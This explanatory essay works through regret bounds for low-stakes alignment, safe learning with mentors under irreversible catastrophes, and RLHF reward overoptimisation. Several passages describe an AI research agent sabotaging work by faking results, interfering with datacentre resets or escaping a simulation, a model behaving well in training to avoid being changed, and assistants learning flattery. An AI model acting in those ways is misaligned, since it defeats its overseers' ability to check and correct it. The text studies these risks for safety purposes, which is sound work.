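Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, a textbook that he has kept updating, proves the standard result. Let *w<sub>t</sub>* be the model's parameters at decision *t*, *w*\* the parameters of a fixed aligned model, and *ℓ<sub>t</sub>*(*w*) the expected loss of a model with parameters *w*. The gradient *g<sub>t</sub>* gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the step size *η* sets how far the parameters move the other way. After one update, the squared distance to the aligned model satisfies

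$$\|w_{t+1}-w^{*}\|^2 \le \|w_t-w^{*}\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t\cdot(w_t-w^{*}) + \eta^2\|g_t\|^2 .$$

The middle term brings the model closer to *w*\*, and the last term is the price of moving in response to a single example.

The proof now needs the losses to be convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on the loss curve never passes below the curve. For a convex loss,

$$\ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(w^{*}) \le g_t\cdot(w_t-w^{*}),$$

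so whenever the model does much worse than the aligned one, the update brings it a good deal closer. Combining the two inequalities and adding up over all decisions gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(w^{*})\right) \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta L^2T}{2},$$

where *D* is the largest distance between any two permitted settings of the parameters and *L* is the largest size of a gradient. Small steps make the first term large, because the model learns slowly. Large steps make the second term large, because it overreacts. The best compromise, *η* = *D*/(*L*√*T*), gives a regret of at most *DL*√*T*.

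Gradients scale with the utilities, so for a given kind of model *L* is proportional to *ρ*. This gives Christiano's formula for *k* = 1, where the constant includes *D*. He works through only this case and expects longer delays to behave similarly.

### How much the formula promises

The maximum possible loss over *T* decisions is *ρT*. If the hidden constant is 1, dividing the target by this maximum gives *k*/√*T*. With a latency of 100 decisions and 100 million decisions in all, the regret is at most 100/10,000, or 1% of the maximum. If the worst output costs one cent more than the best, the regret is at most $10,000 out of a possible $1 million.

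If a single decision could lose a billion dollars, the same 1% would be a quadrillion dollars. Christiano therefore calls the bound meaningful only when *ρk*, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake. A good average is also little help if a loss is permanent. As *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out, a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well later.

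Known results on delayed feedback improve on Christiano's *ρk*√*T*. In *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026) use the example of a recommender, which must serve new visitors while still waiting for clicks from earlier ones. For a fixed delay, they trace the best possible rate to a 2002 argument. In Christiano's notation, this rate is *ρ*√(*kT*), which is smaller by a factor of √*k*.

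With a latency of 100, engineers can achieve this rate by running 100 copies of the learner that take turns making decisions. Each copy receives the feedback on its last decision before its next turn, so it learns as if there were no delay. Over 100 million decisions, each copy makes one million and has a regret of at most 1,000*ρ*. Their total regret is at most 100,000*ρ*, or 0.1% of the maximum.

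| Number of decisions | Christiano's bound, *k* = 100 (share of maximum loss) | Tighter bound, *k* = 100 (share of maximum loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 10% |
| 1 million | 10% | 1% |
| 100 million | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Orabona shows that a single learner can achieve the tighter rate too. The effect of a delay may be milder still when the data are not chosen to cause trouble. According to *Slow Learners are Fast* (2009), a delay of n steps intuitively acts like a learning rate n times larger, because the learner keeps updating in the same direction before it sees the result. When the examples are independent, however, the effect can be much smaller. Similarly, ByteDance's engineers lost little accuracy by updating a few hours late.

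Real delays also vary. Suppose that out of a million decisions, 1,000 get feedback only 500,000 decisions later and the rest get it after ten. The regret caused by delay depends on the square root of the total delay, which is about 22,600 here. Ryabchenko and colleagues describe a scheme that ignores the slowest feedback and accepts a loss of up to one unit for each ignored decision. Skipping those 1,000 decisions reduces the figure to about 4,200, including the loss from skipping them. The scheme helps only if long delays are rare, so it would do little for a company whose customers always take sixty days to cancel.

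### Why changing inputs matter less

A model can do badly after launch because its inputs differ from its training data, a problem known as distribution shift. For example, a shop's recommender trained on spring customers may fail in December. In Christiano's setting, engineers can train the model on December's customers as they arrive instead of having to foresee the change, because the mistakes it makes in the meantime are, by assumption, tolerable.

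The online learning theorem supports this because it assumes nothing about where the losses come from. They may change every day, and an opponent may even choose them to do as much damage as possible.

Retraining alone is not enough, though, and Orabona gives an example in which an obvious method fails completely. The example can be pictured as a shop whose owner sets a dial each morning between −1, for a window full of umbrellas, and +1, for a window full of sunglasses. The shop gains the number on the dial on a sunny day and loses it on a rainy day. The first day is mildly sunny and counts half, and after that rain and sun alternate.

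An owner who always chooses the setting that would have done best so far will display sunglasses on every rainy day and umbrellas on every sunny one. If the dial is at zero on the first day, this owner loses 9,999 over 10,000 days, while an owner who left it at zero would have lost nothing. Gradient descent moves the dial in small steps, and the theorem limits its regret to 200.

That figure compares the shop with the best fixed setting. Someone who knew each day's weather would do far better, and the theorem gives no guarantee relative to that person. Christiano's aligned model may also change over time, while the basic theorem uses a fixed one. He thinks similar methods can handle this, and he would also accept a comparison with the single most capable aligned model at the end of training.

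Continued training could also help with a model that behaves well in training only to avoid being changed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on it for this purpose. The model it considers is under the same training pressure after launch as before, so engineers can train away bad behaviour that appears later if the training signal detects it.

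### Why the objective still has to be right

The theorem applies to whatever loss the engineers supply, so if they supply clicks, it limits only the regret in clicks.

Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, add a term for this. If the training objective leads the system to make mistakes in a fraction *ε* of cases, the regret becomes

$$O\left(\rho k\sqrt{T}+\rho\,\varepsilon\, T\right).$$

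The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so more experience does not reduce the average loss below *ρε*. If the maximum loss is one cent, the latency is 100 and the objective is wrong in 2% of cases, then over 100 million decisions learning costs at most $10,000 and the faulty objective at most $20,000. Over ten billion decisions, these limits rise to $100,000 and $2 million.

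Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by the people who judge a system's outputs to average out during training. They worry about systematic errors, such as judges favoring claims that appeal to their emotions. The shop's biased forecast also had a systematic error.

A good objective is easier to find in the low-stakes setting than in general, because it only has to reward the right behaviour on decisions that arise, rather than in every conceivable situation. But somebody still has to judge new decisions correctly. If a recommender starts to offer medical advice, continued training helps only if the training signal rewards good advice over bad.

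### Neural networks and convexity

Neural networks, the models behind nearly all modern AI, have non-convex loss functions. Such a function can resemble a landscape with two valleys, one deeper than the other. Gradient descent goes downhill from wherever it starts, so it may get stuck in the shallower valley. If that valley is worse by a tenth of a cent per decision, the system loses $100,000 over 100 million decisions, and the total grows in proportion to *T*.

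Christiano admits that researchers usually cannot prove much about gradient descent on neural networks. He expects a similar result anyway, for two reasons. First, poor optimisation holds back unaligned models as well as aligned ones, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Second, any satisfactory alignment method already requires an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one of similar ability. He thinks the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with his view and is prepared to change it if others are not.

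The first reason is weaker than the second. A company choosing whether to let an AI system make decisions needs to know how the system compares with the alternative, which may be a person or simpler software. If training can find only bad models, a system can match the best of them and still be worse than the employee it replaces.

Sublinear regret is possible in principle even with non-convex losses. Orabona sets this as an exercise and tells students to ignore efficiency. One approach is to lay a fine grid over all possible parameter settings, treat each point as an adviser, and gradually give more weight to advisers that do well. Ten values for each of just 100 parameters already give 10<sup>100</sup> advisers, too many for anyone to run the method. The regret bound in the exercise also grows with the number of parameters. With a billion parameters and a constant of 1, the bound falls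 below the maximum possible loss only after about 24 billion decisions.

### Utilities that nobody can observe

The proof also assumes that engineers can compute *U<sub>t</sub>*(*y*) exactly, which they cannot. Which of two outputs is better may depend on facts that stay unknown for years. The definition also depends on how an aligned system would act afterwards, but such a system may not exist.

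Christiano therefore asks only that the system do as well as an aligned one according to reasonable expectations at the time, even if some of its choices turn out badly. This seems fair, since people judge doctors by what they could have known. But the guarantee then depends on the quality of those expectations, and the proof provides no way to check them.

Exact utilities, unlike a log of clicks, would also let the trainer score outputs that the system never gave. For convex losses where the learner sees only the payoff of its own action, Ryabchenko and colleagues prove a weaker bound. Its main term is *T*<sup>3/4</sup> times the square root of the number of parameters, where *T* is the number of decisions. With a million parameters and 100 million decisions, that term is a billion, ten times the maximum possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing. The algorithms in the Yahoo study did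 much better in practice, but they chose from a small pool of articles and made stronger assumptions about how clicks depend on the visitor.

### A recommender in Christiano's terms

Most of Christiano's symbols have an obvious counterpart in a recommender.

| Symbol | Counterpart in a recommender | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| *x<sub>t</sub>* | The visitor and the items available | No serious problem |
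| *y<sub>t</sub>* | The item shown | No serious problem |
| *U<sub>t</sub>*(*y*) | The value of showing the item, including its later effects | The operator observes clicks or viewing time |
| *ρ* | The gap between the best and the worst item on the menu | Unknown if anyone can upload, and larger for vulnerable users |
| *k* | Decisions made before a corrected model is in use | Much longer for harms that the metrics miss |
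| *T* | All decisions over the system's life | No serious problem |

Christiano measures latency in decisions, so an app that makes many decisions can have a high latency even if it updates often. The shopping app in the section on correction makes 100,000 suggestions an hour. If it updates its model hourly, *k* is 100,000, and in a year *T* is 876 million. Christiano's formula then permits a regret of about 340% of the maximum possible loss, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 100%. The bound would fall below 100% only after more than eleven years of suggestions.

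The tighter formula gives about 1.1% for the same year. It depends only on *k*/*T*, which here is one divided by the number of hourly updates, so traffic cancels out. A hundred times as many customers would make Christiano's percentage ten times larger and leave the tighter one unchanged. A busy recommender therefore needs the improvement from *k*√*T* to √(*kT*) for the guarantee to be useful.

The failure for *U<sub>t</sub>* is the most damaging in the table. In principle, the definition can account for the harms described in the previous section. If one sad video makes a teenager more likely to watch the next, or a political video changes what somebody wants, the value of showing the video includes those later effects. A system trained on the true utilities would learn to avoid such videos. Twitter's algorithm learned from engagement instead, so its errors belong in the term that grows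 in proportion to *T*.

Even a perfect objective of this kind would control only the sum of losses. Whether a company should treat a small loss to many people as equal to a large loss to one depends on how the company defines utility, which the proof does not specify.

### Making a setting low-stakes on purpose

Christiano's assumption is about the situation in which a system operates, so engineers can try to make the assumption true. Buhl and colleagues sketch how an AI company might do this for an AI agent that uses tools to carry out AI research. They want to prevent the agent from sabotaging the research, for example by faking results.

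The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for a fixed period such as 12 hours, and receive something like a research paper. They then reset the datacentre. During training, two AI systems debate whether an answer is correct, and a model that imitates human judges decides who wins. Debates about the agent's actions continue after launch and supply the signal for further training.

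The safety argument holds only if sabotage needs more bad actions to succeed than the agent can commit in one run. If sabotage takes 50 bad actions, and the agent makes 1,000 decisions per run with an error rate of 1%, an average run contains only ten bad actions. But a hundred runs contain about 1,000, more than enough for sabotage if the agent could coordinate them. The argument therefore depends on keeping the runs separate, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a system might interfere with the reset. Continued training could also make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to do the same damage.

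They do not think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques, and they expect the low-stakes assumption to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope that earlier systems, working under careful restrictions, could do some of the research needed to make later ones safe.

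## Why the guarantee fails when an action cannot be undone

Christiano's guarantee assumes that engineers can retrain a system before its mistakes do serious harm. In a high-stakes setting they may not get the chance, because one decision, or a few, can cause a catastrophe. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are not willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian.

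A catastrophe in this sense can harm just one person. A surgeon who removes a patient's only healthy kidney has taken an unrecoverable action, one whose harm neither the patient nor the hospital can repair. The hospital may train its surgeons better afterwards, but that doesn't help this patient. Researchers who worry about superintelligence have larger harms in mind. In the AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler says that a really intelligent system with almost any influence over the world could probably cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a few actions if it wanted to.

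### When one decision can lose everything

Suppose everything at stake is worth *W*, and a single decision could destroy all of it. Then *ρ*, the most that one decision can change the outcome, equals *W*. With a latency of one decision and a constant of 1, Christiano's limit on regret becomes

$$\rho\sqrt{T} = W\sqrt{T} \ge W.$$

Nobody can lose more than *W*, so the limit rules nothing out. The tighter version for delayed feedback fails in the same way.

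When a loss cannot be undone, the guarantee becomes less useful as the system gains experience. The previous section expressed regret as a percentage of *ρT*, the most that *T* bad decisions could lose, and that percentage fell as *T* grew. This comparison makes sense for a shop, which can lose a cent on each of a million suggestions, but people can lose their life savings only once. If an automated adviser could wipe out savings of $100,000 with one trade, the guarantee's limit on regret after 10,000 trades would be $10 million, a hundred times what the client owned.

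Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* excludes such cases by assuming that AI systems cannot corrupt their own training quickly or seize resources from people.

### How small risks compound

Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each time it acts, provided it has not already caused one. Its chance of causing at least one in *N* actions is

$$1 - \left(1 - 10^{-6}\right)^{N}.$$

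| Number of actions | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

If engineers score each action by its chance of avoiding catastrophe, the system's average score is 99.9999%, however many actions it takes. To keep the total risk over a million actions to 1%, they would have to reduce the risk per action to about one in 100 million.

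The table assumes that the risk stays the same after every safe action, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of having a flaw that would certainly cause a catastrophe on its first action. A system that survives its first action is safe for good, so the total risk over a million actions is still one in a million. An operator has to know whether a risk recurs, and a record without catastrophes is little help in finding out.

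### Multiplying payoffs instead of adding them

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) builds compounding into its measure of success. Its coauthor Stuart Russell also made the argument from commercial incentives. The paper counts any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error, as a catastrophe.

In their model, the payoff *μ<sub>t</sub>* of an action is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through all *T* steps. The researchers compare the agent with a mentor, such as an experienced doctor, who would have faced the same situations:

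$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^{\text{mentor}} - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^{\text{agent}}.$$

If the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent's payoffs over three steps are 0.99, 1 and 0.98, the agent survives with probability 0.99 × 1 × 0.98 ≈ 0.97. Its regret is about 3%.

Sublinear regret, the target in the low-stakes setting, is far too weak here because it only requires the average regret per decision to tend to zero. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to tend to zero, which they call subconstant regret. The next table compares three agents that have a perfectly safe mentor and whose risk per action falls as the planned number of actions, *T*, rises.

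| Risk per action | Sum of the risks | Chance of catastrophe, *T* = 10,000 | Chance of catastrophe, *T* = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√*T* | √*T* | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1/*T* | 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 1/(*T*√*T*) | 1/√*T* | 1% | 0.1% |

All three agents have an average risk that tends to zero, so all three would pass the low-stakes test. Only the third becomes safe.

The requirement is that total risk be lower for a longer deployment than for a shorter one. Since risk already taken never goes away, an operator who plans a longer deployment has to make the agent more cautious from the first day.

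### Why the agent has to ask

A recommender learns about an unfamiliar article by showing it to people. This method fails in high-stakes settings because of what *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* calls the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and nothing in its experience indicates which is which. Trying either action could leave the agent with low rewards permanently, but avoiding both could mean missing the high rewards.

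Plaut and colleagues therefore let the agent consult the mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation. This is the agent's only feedback. It never observes its payoffs, because in real life people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The researchers want both the agent's regret and the share of decisions on which it asks for help to tend to zero.

The agent can't ask about everything, so it has to apply old advice to new situations. For this the researchers assume local generalisation, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Let *m*(*x*) be the mentor's action in situation *x*. For any other situation *x*′,

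$$\left|\mu_t\big(x, m(x)\big) - \mu_t\big(x, m(x')\big)\right| \le L\,\|x - x'\|,$$

where the right-hand side is the distance between the two situations multiplied by a constant *L*.

For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably suits a similar spot of 3.1 mm. If *L* is 0.05 per millimetre, reusing the decision changes the risk by at most half a percentage point. The assumption would fail if the danger jumped at exactly 3 mm and the agent compared spots only by size. It would hold again if the agent used a description that placed the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know *L*, but it needs to measure how far a new situation is from the ones it has asked about.

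### Why occasional questions may not be enough

Local generalisation alone cannot make the agent both safe and independent. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of decisions on which an agent asks for help tends to zero, then in the worst case its regret tends to 1. In that case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof constructs an environment in which each piece of advice is useful only in a small area. Each situation is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. Suppose the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections and *L* is 1. In each section, one action is safe, while the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to one in 20,000 in the middle. The safe action varies unpredictably from section to section, so advice about one section doesn't help the agent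 in the next.

Now let the agent take a million actions and ask 1,000 questions, each in a different section. It knows nothing about the other 9,000 sections, so it guesses wrongly there about half the time. The average risk of a wrong action is one in 40,000, and the risks add up to

$$0.9 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.5 \times \frac{1}{40{,}000} \approx 11.$$

The agent survives about once in 77,000 runs. The mentor, who knows the safe action everywhere, survives every time.

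This works only with the right number of sections. With a million sections, the risk of a wrong action would never exceed one in two million, and even an agent that was always wrong would survive at least 61% of the time. The proof therefore makes the number of sections grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of actions.

This is a worst case, and few real problems are likely to consist of thousands of unrelated compartments. But Plaut and colleagues show that the result holds even if the agent knows *L*, has seen the full list of situations in advance, and lacks only the mentor's answers.

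### When asking works

The paper's second main result is positive. It adds the assumption that the mentor's policy, the rule that assigns an action to each situation, belongs to a known and reasonably simple set. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which every possible combination of actions matches some policy in the set.

Suppose every policy in the set has the form "operate if the spot is larger than some cutoff." For a single spot, either answer is possible with a suitable cutoff. For two spots of different sizes, no cutoff results in operating on the smaller one and leaving the larger one alone, so the VC dimension is 1. In the environment with 10,000 sections, any combination of answers was possible, so the VC dimension was 10,000.

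The proof also requires the situations to be spread out enough that an opponent can influence which ones are likely but cannot pick them exactly. Plaut and colleagues can drop this condition if the set of policies passes a stricter test of simplicity.

The agent starts with a weighted list of candidate policies. On a randomly chosen share of decisions, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of the candidates that would have acted differently. On the rest, it draws a candidate according to the weights and searches for a similar situation in which the mentor chose the action this candidate proposes. If it finds one, it takes the action; otherwise, it asks the mentor.

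The weights keep wrong actions rare, and the search for a similar case limits the harm that a wrong action can do. Let *n* be the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of wrong actions is at most about *T*<sup>1/(2*n*+1)</sup>, and each adds a risk of at most about *T*<sup>−2/(2*n*+1)</sup>. The total is

$$T^{1/(2n+1)} \times T^{-2/(2n+1)} = T^{-1/(2n+1)},$$

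which tends to zero. The agent makes more mistakes in a longer deployment, but the harm each can do shrinks faster than their number grows.

With a million actions, the formulas give these rough limits:

| Number of features | Total added risk | Share of actions on which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 14% | 37% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% |

The agent does well with one feature, but with ten, reducing the added risk to 1% would take about 10<sup>42</sup> actions. A medical scan has far more than ten features, so a hospital could not rely on the theorem's numbers, although the theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle. The result also compares the agent only with its mentor, so an agent that matches a dangerous mentor is dangerous too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that where no safe mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

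### Earning rewards as well as surviving

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics*, the 2025 follow-up by Plaut, Russell and two colleagues, studies agents that must also earn rewards. In its setting, each action affects which situations come next, and some changes are permanent.

In such a world, the choice of performance measure matters a great deal. One existing measure scores an agent only on whether it does as well as possible from its current state. An agent that has chosen Hell gets a perfect score, since nothing it does there makes any difference. The follow-up instead runs the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point and compares the results. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the whole difference counts against the agent.

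The paper proves that an agent can approach its mentor's average reward while asking for help on a share of decisions that tends to zero. The key step turns an earlier guarantee about catastrophe into one about reward. The earlier guarantee covers every kind of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation, so the proof can treat straying from the situations the mentor would have reached as a catastrophe. If the chance that the agent ever strays is at most 1%, then over a million actions worth up to one point each, it loses at most about 10,000 points on average by straying, or 1% of the possible total.

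According to the paper, this may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high rewards and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment without resets. However, its limits on lost reward and questions improve very slowly as the number of actions grows. With ten features and a million actions, both could still be about 53% of the maximum, ignoring constants and logarithms.

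The method also has to detect unfamiliar situations perfectly, which the paper describes as a major open problem. An agent that mistakes a new situation for a familiar one will act instead of asking, which is the error the method is meant to prevent. The paper also assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant about its situation and knows which set of policies the mentor's belongs to. It concludes that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

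### Agents that try everything

Without a mentor, an agent must explore for itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that enough exploration ruins an agent in a dangerous world.

The theorem concerns asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually behave as well as possible from whatever situation they are in. This standard is so lenient that an agent in Hell gets a perfect score. The agent must meet it in every environment that a computer program could generate, including those where no situation ever recurs.

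Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, had already designed such an agent, called Inq. It is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Its chance of exploring tends to zero, but it never stops exploring for good. To see how this is possible, consider an agent that explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t*. Its chance of exploring at the millionth step is only one in a million, but the average number of times it has explored grows without limit, from about 14 by the millionth step to about 28 by the trillionth.

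The 2020 theorem adds an assumption called "No Heaven," that nothing the agent can do will keep its reward close to the maximum forever. Under this assumption, every possible event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if, after a certain time, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with even a small fixed probability.

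The proof first shows that the agent tries everything. Suppose it has tested some plan nine times with poor results. A program could generate a world that matches everything the agent has seen but grants maximum rewards forever after the tenth attempt. The agent's guarantee covers every such world, and the agent would fail in this one if it never made a tenth attempt. So it tries again, and the same reasoning applies to the eleventh. The No Heaven assumption matters because an agent that already had the best possible future would have no reason to keep looking.

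If a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, the chance of destruction is 63% after 100 attempts and 99.996% after 1,000. The agent can avoid this only by losing the ability to carry out any such plan. Cohen and colleagues call that incapacitation, because an agent with much power in the real world can nearly always find some way to destroy itself. They point out that staff at mental hospitals know even a pen gives a patient this ability.

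The same argument applies to events that harm other people. If an agent of this kind keeps getting opportunities to cause a nuclear accident, it will eventually cause one, even if it doesn't want to.

The theorem gives no date for the disaster, which might come only after billions of years. It also applies only to agents guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal, which is a very demanding standard. Cohen and colleagues mention AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward given its beliefs. AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal because it may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk and stop, and they consider this behaviour reasonable. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he didn't meet the standard either.

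A familiar standard of success is the wrong one for engineers to aim for. The researchers propose a more modest agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The researchers acknowledge that Mentee is not guaranteed to be safe overall, since it can still misjudge a danger when it acts on its own beliefs.

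### Ways to avoid an unrecoverable mistake

A mentor has to be safe, available and able to act in time. It also matters whether the mentor demonstrates actions or merely vetoes them, because a person's demonstrations can be safe in cases where their approval is not. Cohen and Hutter (2020) warn in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that a supervisor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster. The same person might never carry out that sequence because it is too complicated to think of.

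Prior knowledge of which actions are safe can replace the mentor. *Online Learning 3*, a theoretical essay on learning with catastrophes, assumes that at least one option carries no risk of catastrophe and that the learner has usable overestimates of how often it should check for danger. Some other methods start from a complete safe policy. Engineers at a power station can supply one because they know a range of settings that has worked for years, but such knowledge is scarcest for actions nobody has taken before.

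Resets make a catastrophe recoverable. Designers can let a robot crash thousands of times in a simulator because it can start again each time. But the reset must restore everything that matters, and *Online Learning 2* notes that failures during training stop being acceptable if the system can escape its simulation. Buhl and colleagues face the same problem with their isolated datacentre. Resets also protect only the training period, and Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations once it leaves the laboratory.

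Engineers could instead try to limit each action's risk of catastrophe. If each of *T* actions has a risk of at most *p*, the total risk is at most *pT*, whether or not the risks are independent. To keep this bound at 1% over a million actions, *p* must be one in 100 million. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take about 300 million trials without a failure.

No fixed limit is enough for a system that runs indefinitely, because any constant risk eventually becomes a near certainty. The limit has to tighten as the system keeps acting. If the risk of the *t*-th action is at most

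$$\frac{0.01}{t(t+1)},$$

the total never exceeds 1%, but by the millionth action the permitted risk is only about one in 100 trillion.

Cohen and Hutter design an agent with a limit that covers its whole lifetime. The agent considers many possible models of the world and keeps the most probable ones, enough to cover a chosen share of its beliefs, such as 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst case across those models.

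Suppose a pessimistic agent gives four models probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. A bold plan is worth 0.9 under the first two and nothing under the third, while a cautious plan is worth 0.6 under all four. A 95% pessimist has to include the third model, so it chooses the cautious plan. An 85% pessimist needs only the first two models, so it chooses the bold one.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with probability as close to 1 as its designers like, never be the first to cause a given kind of event. If such an event ever happens, the mentor causes the first one while acting on the agent's behalf. The designers don't have to describe the event precisely, which helps when they cannot list every possible disaster.

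Nobody can compute the agent's behaviour in general, so engineers would have to rely on approximations that might lose the guarantee. The theorem covers welcome events as well as unwelcome ones, so enough pessimism to prevent an unprecedented disaster might also prevent the agent from finding an unprecedented cure.

### Why a recommender can learn by trial and error

Yahoo's news recommender had none of these protections for its individual choices. It did not ask an editor before showing a visitor an unfamiliar article, and it didn't need to, because an ignored article left the next visitor's options unchanged.

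A recommender that behaved like Cohen and colleagues' curious agent would keep showing every article, even those that had done badly before. Yahoo would lose clicks, but it could still run its front page the next day. It would not need to restore the world to an earlier state after a bad choice, or prove that fewer than one choice in 100 million was bad.

The editors' approval of the pool was a kind of prior knowledge, but a rough check was enough. If a system could cause a catastrophe, a single bad option that the editors missed might cause one.

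Some recommender errors are unrecoverable too. If a video about despair contributes to a teenager's suicide, no later recommendation can make up for it. The setting is high-stakes for that viewer, even if the platform's average results barely change. So trial and error is the wrong way to learn which videos are safe to show.

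## Chat assistants trained on human preferences

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are language models that answer whatever their users type. They also learn partly from users' reactions, and people ask them about far more serious things than which video to watch. The best-known way to train them on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train the model using a reward learned from people's judgements of its outputs.

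### How RLHF works

Developers start with a model trained on an enormous amount of writing to continue text. They first train it further on examples of good answers, so that it answers a question instead of, say, adding more questions.

People then compare answers. For example, a user asks whether to quit a steady job to sell homemade candles, and the model writes two replies. Reply A points out that the user has no savings, and reply B calls the plan inspired. A judge picks the better reply, and the developers collect many such choices.

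Judges cannot read every answer that a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what the judges would choose. It gives each answer a score *r*. A common formula turns the scores of two answers into the probability that a judge prefers A to B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A scores one point higher, and 88% if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the judges' actual choices as well as possible.

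The developers can now optimise the assistant. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Companies may combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

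With enough optimisation, the assistant will find answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) is the probability that the starting model gives answer *y*, and *π*(*y*) the probability that the new one does, training maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

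The second sum is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge, and *β* sets how heavily the objective penalizes divergence. The best possible model under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*<sup>*r*(*y*)/*β*</sup> and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model gives the candle-maker the frank reply 90% of the time and the flattering one 10% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores the flattering reply one point higher. The trained model then flatters 23% of the time with *β* = 1 and 86% of the time with *β* = 0.25. A strong penalty reduces the benefit of correct scores along with the damage from wrong ones.

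### How far a chatbot resembles a recommender

A chatbot that answers a single question has a lot in common with a recommender. It produces one output per request, and a person reads the output before acting on it. A cook who sees that a recipe calls for a cup of salt can look for a different recipe. The company also gets feedback on a huge scale, because users can rate answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It can also test a new version on a few users first.

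A chatbot differs from a recommender mainly in that it composes its output instead of picking it from a list. If a model chooses among 100,000 tokens (fragments of text) at each of 100 positions, it can produce 10<sup>500</sup> different answers. Most are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones for editors to check in advance. A company can filter answers as the model writes them, but the filter usually has to judge what the text means, which is much harder than checking that a video is less than a week old.

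The harm a chatbot's mistake can do also depends partly on what users ask. Anyone can ask a chatbot which mushrooms are edible, a question a film recommender never has to answer. The worst answer would be deadly, and it may look as sensible as the right one.

### How a small average error can produce a bad assistant

Developers can test a reward model by measuring its average error on a sample of answers. This average can be badly misleading, because optimisation selects for answers that the reward model overrates, just as a shop's recommender selects for products that it overrates.

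Suppose that 9,999 of every 10,000 answers in the sample are worth 1, and the reward model correctly scores them 1. The remaining answer encourages a user's dangerous plan. It is worth −10, but the reward model scores it 2. The average error is only 12/10,000, or 0.0012. But an assistant that maximises the score will give the dangerous answer to every request, with a regret of 11 each time.

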